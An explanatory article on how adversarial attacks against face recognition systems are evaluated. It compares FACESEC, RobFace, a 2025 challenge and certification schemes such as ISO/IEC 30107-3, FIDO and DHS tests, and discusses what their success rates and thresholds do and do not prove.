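The choice of threshold can greatly change how many attacks succeed. Suppose an impersonation attack produces five altered photographs at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 degrees from the target. Four succeed at the RobFR benchmark's lenient threshold of 73.5 degrees, but only one succeeds at *Drishti*'s threshold of 44 degrees. If the same five angles came from a dodging attack, one would succeed at 73.5 degrees and four at 44.

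A developer could therefore make either kind of attack look rare by choosing a suitable threshold. A test is useful to an operator only if it uses the deployed system's threshold, keeps it fixed, and reports the ordinary error rates at that threshold. For dodging, it also has to exclude pairs that the system fails to match without any attack, or at least report how many there are. Otherwise those failures count as successful attacks, which inflates the number of successful attacks against a poor matcher.

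### Smallest successful changes and robustness curves

A success rate for one perturbation budget doesn't show what happens at other budgets. A tester can instead search for the smallest successful perturbation for each pair i, written εᵢ. The robustness curve then gives the success rate at every budget:

S(ε) = share of pairs with εᵢ ≤ ε

The median smallest change is the budget at which this curve reaches 50%. Two networks with the same median can have very different curves. Suppose attacks on five pairs first succeed at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 grey levels on network A, and at 0.2, 0.5, 2.0, 5.0 and 8.0 levels on network B. Both medians are 2.0. An attacker with a budget of one level defeats none of A's pairs and two of B's, while an attacker with a budget of four levels defeats all of A's and three of B's.

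An attacker who can choose among victims or photographs needs only the easiest pair to succeed, so the low end of the curve matters most. In that case, network A would be safer, even though network B resists large changes better.

Each εᵢ is also only an upper limit on the smallest change that works, because a better search might find a smaller one. The curve offers a check on the search. With an unlimited budget, an impersonator could replace their photograph with the target's, so the success rate should rise to 100%, or close to it if the system sometimes rejects genuine pictures. If the curve levels off at 60%, the search is missing attacks that exist for most or all of the remaining pairs.

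For glasses and patches, testers can instead plot attack success against the area covered. They should report results for each wearer as well as the average.

### FACESEC's four dimensions

*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposes organising such tests by the kind of change, the attacker's knowledge, the attacker's goal, and whether the attacker can compute a separate pattern for each photograph or needs one that works for many. The change can be a faint perturbation of the whole picture, patterned glasses, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, or a face mask with a grid of coloured squares. The attacker may know the network's training data, its design, both or neither.

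An attacker without full knowledge of the target system trains substitute networks and relies on attacks that fool them transferring to the target. The table shows how often dodging succeeded this way against a version of FaceNet that classified each face as one of a fixed list of 100 people.

| Attack | Attacker knows neither | Training data only | Design only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint change, up to 8 grey levels | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
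| Glasses | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| Stickers | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| Face mask | 30% | 42% | 83% | 100% |

Knowing the network's design helped the attacker far more than knowing its training data, and the same was true in most tests of the other four networks. This matters for products built from public components, since an attacker can learn or guess their design without access to the training photographs. A vendor who tests only with unrelated substitute networks can therefore report a success rate of 1% for an attack that succeeds 92% of the time when the attacker knows the design.

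Tong and colleagues also tested systems that compare embeddings, using a threshold that lets one stranger in 1,000 pass. They conclude that these systems are more vulnerable than those with fixed lists, but their results support this only for physical objects, not for faint changes. Without any knowledge of FaceNet, for example, stickers succeeded in 13% of cases, compared with 1% for fixed lists, and glasses in 54%, compared with 13%. Faint changes succeeded less often than with fixed lists, at 55% compared with 83%, and at 26% compared with 40% on a second network, VGGFace. A system with a threshold can reject a partly covered face without mistaking it for someone else, so the covering itself may explain some of the objects' success. The main comparison included no plain masks or stickers to measure this effect.

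A mask pattern shared by 20 photographs still succeeded in 56% to 91% of cases across the five networks, while a shared pattern on glasses succeeded in 2% to 62%.

The framework is most useful for showing that resistance to one kind of change may not extend to another. Tong and colleagues retrained the fixed-list networks with DOA, which trains a network on patches. Attacks with patterned masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five networks. On FaceNet, retraining cut the success rate of mask attacks from 100% to 24%, but it helped much less against glasses and stickers.

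In FACESEC, an attacker with full knowledge uses the gradient of the network under test, which is a fair test of a defence that acts only during training. None of the attacks is designed to get past a detector or a purifier, so the framework would need additions to test those defences. The test sets are small, with 100 frontal photographs for the embedding systems, so one photograph shifts a result by one percentage point.

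The researchers also added every object to the picture digitally. They argue that this gives a cautious estimate, because a printed object faces more restrictions than a simulated one. The argument is sound for a given network and search method, but the simulation doesn't show how much of the effect would survive a real camera or whether a liveness check would stop the wearer.

### RobFace: a fixed set of test pictures

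Attacking each new version of a product takes time and expertise, and usually requires access to its parameters. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, instead provide RobFace, a collection of altered face pictures computed in advance. The tester runs the system on these pictures and counts the errors. Zhang and Sun report that this is more than 200 times faster than existing methods.

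The test pictures fall into groups, including faint pixel changes measured by different norms, facial accessories, and natural distortions such as lens curvature. The tester scores each group separately. A tester might set limits of 5% and 10% of the picture for glasses and 10 and 15 degrees for curvature, then report a score for each of the four limits.

RobFace relies on transfer, meaning that the same adversarial picture can fool several networks. Zhang and Sun started with many such pictures and used an optimisation program to choose a combination whose scores would correlate strongly with those from slower methods. They then checked the result on networks that weren't used in the selection. They report that RobFace's estimates agree with direct attacks and theoretical measures for each kind of change.

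That agreement makes the suite a reasonable tool for comparing ordinary networks or successive versions of one product, but a high score doesn't prove that a system is secure. Zhang and Sun define robustness as the probability that no allowed change to a picture alters the decision. An error on a test picture proves that a harmful change exists, but correct answers on a fixed set don't rule out harmful changes that weren't tested.

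The attacks in the suite also do not adapt to the system under test. A system that randomly resizes its input images, or uses an unusual network, could disrupt the precomputed patterns and score well while remaining easy to attack directly. Developers could also train on the published images. To prevent memorisation, Zhang and Sun let the tester generate a different selection from a secret random number, but the attacks are still not adapted to the system.

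### The 2025 challenge

The Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025 had a much larger test set than FACESEC. Tremoço and colleagues started with 11,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs of good-quality pictures, similar to visa photographs. They made 44,000 dodging attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks from these pairs, and kept the set secret from the entrants.

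The test used four attacks. One changes the most significant bits of the pixel values, which visibly damages the picture, and another draws a grid of black lines over the face. The other two use the gradients of an ArcFace model. SI-FGSM averages gradients over scaled copies of the picture so that the attack transfers better, and PI-FGSM concentrates the change in small patches. The table shows the success rates against the winning matcher, FaceNet with a blur, and the runner-up, which used a restoration network to clean the pictures.

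| Attack | Goal | FaceNet with blur | Matcher with restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant bits | Dodging | 81.75% | 99.95% |
| Black grid | Dodging | 71.09% | 73.15% |
| PI-FGSM | Dodging | 40.63% | 27.57% |
| SI-FGSM | Dodging | 14.00% | 20.81% |
| PI-FGSM | Impersonation | 19.84% | 13.87% |
| SI-FGSM | Impersonation | 6.10% | 10.86% |

The organisers ranked the matchers by a single score, (1 − equal error rate) × (1 − attack success rate). The winner had an overall equal error rate of 25.9% and an overall attack success rate of 30.8%, so it scored 0.741 × 0.692 = 0.51. The score does not show the range from 6% to 82% in the table, or that the runner-up resisted PI-FGSM better. A bank worried about impersonation would learn more from the last two rows of the table than from the score.

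The two most successful attacks damage or cover so much of the picture that the matcher loses information, as with an ordinary disguise. Neither is computed against a network. Their success shows that the entries perform badly on degraded pictures, but it is weaker evidence about how they handle adversarial patterns.

The design's largest gap is that every entry was tested on the same precomputed pictures. Most of the attacks were new to the entrants, but none were tailored to a particular entry's defence. Blurring is a fixed operation, so an attacker who knew about it could compute the gradient through the blur and FaceNet together. The organisers also don't state the threshold they used to calculate success rates, which makes it hard to apply the figures to a deployed system.

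| | FACESEC | RobFace | 2025 challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks used to compute attacks | The tested system or substitutes | Other networks, in advance | One ArcFace model, in advance |
| Adaptive attacks | Partly, with full knowledge | No | No |
| Objects on the face | Simulated glasses, stickers and masks | Simulated accessories | Simulated grid |
| Most suitable use | Finding which attacks and knowledge matter | Checking successive versions | Ranking many entries on the same pictures |

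The three approaches complement each other. A developer could run a fixed suite on every version, then attack the release candidate with full access, as Yang and colleagues did with the networks in RobFR. If the product includes a detector, a purifier or any randomness, someone who knows how that defense works then needs to design an attack against it. Only this last step tests whether the defense still works once attackers have studied it.

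### Changing one attribute at a time

None of these methods shows whether a system relies on glasses, hair or other spurious features. A tester could find out by changing one attribute at a time, as in the experiments with synthetic faces, but using the complete product at its deployed threshold.

To test for false rejections, volunteers would enrol and then return with one thing changed, such as their glasses, fringe or beard, while the camera, pose and lighting stayed the same. The tester would count how many accepted pairs became rejected. A control group who changed nothing would show how many decisions change by chance. To test for false acceptances, pairs of different people would put on the same glasses or wigs, and the tester would count how many rejected pairs became accepted.

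Counting decisions matters because the same shift in score can be harmless in one system and serious in another. Suppose that removing a person's glasses lowers the cosine similarity by exactly 0.02 in each of 1,000 genuine pairs. If three pairs scored less than 0.02 above the threshold, three more users are locked out. If a stricter threshold puts 60 pairs in that range, 60 more users are locked out.

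Such a test would reveal simple disguises that fool the system, and developers could use the results to choose which attributes to vary in their training data. It can't replace an attack search, which also covers faint patterns that no volunteer could wear. Attributes that have no effect individually may also change a decision when combined.

### Standards for false faces and injected images

Buyers rarely run such tests themselves and rely on independent laboratories. For attacks in front of the camera, the laboratories mostly follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing the detection of presentation attacks. It provides three main error rates:

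- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the liveness check classifies as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the liveness check classifies as attacks.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impersonation attempts that the whole system accepts, so the false face has to pass both the liveness check and the matcher.

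Laboratories calculate attack rates separately for each type of false face, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a system accepts 1% of attacks for each of nine types and 60% for a tenth, the average is only 6.9%, but an attacker would use the tenth type.

The difference between APCER, which measures errors by the liveness check, and IAPAR, which measures errors by the whole system, matters for adversarial glasses. A liveness check that classifies the wearer's face as genuine is arguably correct, so only a test of the whole system would reveal the matcher's error. ISO/IEC 30107-3 allows tests with such glasses in principle but leaves the choice of attacks to the laboratory or certification scheme. A claim that a product passed a test under the standard therefore means little without the list of attacks and the limit for passing.

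CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification from the European standards body CEN, covers the detection of injection attacks. Testers have to consider both the false picture and the route by which it enters the system. According to Biometric Update, Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics sorts the routes into six groups, of which four involve a false or modified capture device and two replace the data after capture. An injected picture could carry an adversarial perturbation, and a system that accepts only pictures from its own camera would block that picture. A good result would therefore show that the route is closed, but the matcher could still be vulnerable to the perturbation.

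Testers also have to confirm that their attacks would work without the defence. Stephanie Schuckers said that in most of the public deepfake collections her laboratory examined, the synthetic faces did not match the people they were meant to imitate. Catching such images raises a detector's score even though the face matcher would have rejected them anyway.

### What FIDO certification covers

The FIDO Alliance combines limits on ordinary errors with tests of false faces. Its *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 of the requirements as active, and the figures here come from that version. In 2026 the Alliance prepared version 5.0, which according to Biometric Update brings the rules for remote face checks closer to NIST's digital identity guidelines. The reported changes concern ordinary accuracy rather than computed attacks, and include more volunteers in the stricter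 tests and lower limits on false acceptance and false rejection.

For each product, the laboratory chooses 14 types of false face. A layperson could make six of them within a day, such as a printed photograph, a picture on a phone, or a video animated from one photograph with an easily available deepfake tool. The other eight, such as paper masks or videos based on more footage, take some skill and up to a week to make. Silicone masks and 3D-printed faces belong to a third level, which the certification doesn't require.

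For each of 15 volunteers, the laboratory makes 14 false faces, one of each type, and tries each one ten times. That gives 150 attempts per type and 2,100 in total. A product for remote identity checks may accept at most 7% of the attempts with any one type, and 4% overall. For device logins, the limit per type is 7% or 15%, depending on the level of certification. The vendor must keep the threshold used to measure false acceptances, so it can't use a strict setting for attacks and a lenient one for genuine users.

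Four of the eight harder attack types must suit the product's technology, so the test is partly adaptive. But the laboratory gives the vendor its attack recipes and materials well in advance, and the programme concentrates on attacks that need little expertise. FIDO's examples for faces include no computed glasses, patches or perturbations. The test counts only acceptances, so it does not measure dodging.

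Version 4.1 requires a much lighter check of protection against injected pictures. The vendor of a remote identity product describes its safeguards in writing, and the laboratory verifies that the documentation meets the requirement. The FIDO Alliance says later versions may include penetration testing, in which the laboratory would try to defeat the safeguards.

### What no successes in 150 attempts proves

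Suppose a product rejects all 150 attempts with one type of false face. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.02

The true success rate could therefore still be about 2%. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of attempts, also gives 2% (3/150). FIDO allows at most five attempts at a remote identity check. An attacker with a 2% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in five independent attempts almost 10% of the time.

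FIDO's 150 attempts are not fully independent, because they consist of ten tries with each of 15 false faces. In the extreme case where all ten tries with each face always had the same result, the test would contain only 15 separate observations, and the same calculation would give an upper limit of 18%.

A product can also pass despite some successful attacks. FIDO's 7% limit allows ten in 150 attempts, and even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 11% at 95% confidence.

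These limits apply only to the kind of attack that the laboratory tried. Even if the system rejects every paper mask, glasses with a pattern computed to fool it could still succeed often. Repeating one attack gives a more precise estimate of its success rate, but the laboratory can reduce the risk of having missed a better attack only by trying a wider range of attacks or adapting them to the system.

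### Government guidelines and tests

NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, set out how US federal agencies should verify people online. Schuckers points out that the part on identity proofing, SP 800-63A, requires an independent evaluation of biometric systems, which FIDO's certification is meant to help vendors provide. Whether that evaluation covers adversarial patterns depends on the attacks included in the test the vendor chooses.

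In the DHS tests, products varied widely even against conventional false faces. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three of six active liveness checks, which ask the user to do something, met the limit on missed attacks. Only one of 12 passive checks, which need no action, met it, missing 1.7% of attacks and rejecting fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active product missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just above the 5% limit for such rejections.

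Vendor descriptions give some idea of the attacks. Facephi, a company that took part in a DHS liveness evaluation, lists printed and displayed pictures, paper masks, replayed video, and sophisticated attacks that need specialised hardware. It doesn't mention patterns computed to fool a face matcher.

DHS is now expanding the programme to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). Each company that enters a deepfake detector will contribute 1,000 fakes that its own product catches but others may miss, according to Biometric Update. This should produce a harder test than a standard collection, but nobody adapts the fakes to a particular detector, and the test would not include an attack that defeats every contributor's detector. DHS plans to update the false faces in its liveness test regularly and continue testing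 into 2027. The new round also tests matching on dim and blurred selfies, which measures ordinary reliability rather than resistance to attack.

A buyer can't yet link every result to a product, because DHS publishes the results under aliases unless a company identifies itself. DHS expects to name companies by default from the third round.

| Standard or programme | What it tests or requires | Computed perturbations and artefacts |
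|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Methods and error rates for attacks in front of the camera | Possible, if the laboratory chooses to include artefacts |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Detection of injected pictures | Tests the route, not the matcher's resistance |
| FIDO 4.1 | Ordinary errors, 14 types of false face, written injection safeguards | Not among its examples |
| NIST SP 800-63 | Independent evaluation | Depends on the evaluation |
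| DHS tests | Matching, documents, liveness and, from the new round, deepfakes | None in the published descriptions |

A certificate from any of these can be good evidence of how a system handles strangers, photographs or masks. An operator who also wants evidence about adversarial attacks must ask for a separate test, under a contract that specifies what the attacker knows, which attacks are tried and what threshold is used.

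### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions adversarial examples directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that use inputs designed to make a model err. The article also covers attacks on training data and pretrained components. It sets no maximum success rate for attacks and prescribes no particular test, so a provider has to justify its measures by the risks of the intended use.

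The duty doesn't apply to every face recognition system. The act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, such as searching for people with street cameras, but the same entry excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A bank's selfie check or a phone's face login would normally be excluded. Dodging is the main concern for street cameras, and FIDO's certification doesn't cover that attack.

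Under the act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 would apply to the high-risk uses on this list from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027 at the latest. When the duty binds a particular provider therefore depends on any amendment adopted since, which can be checked in the consolidated text of the act.
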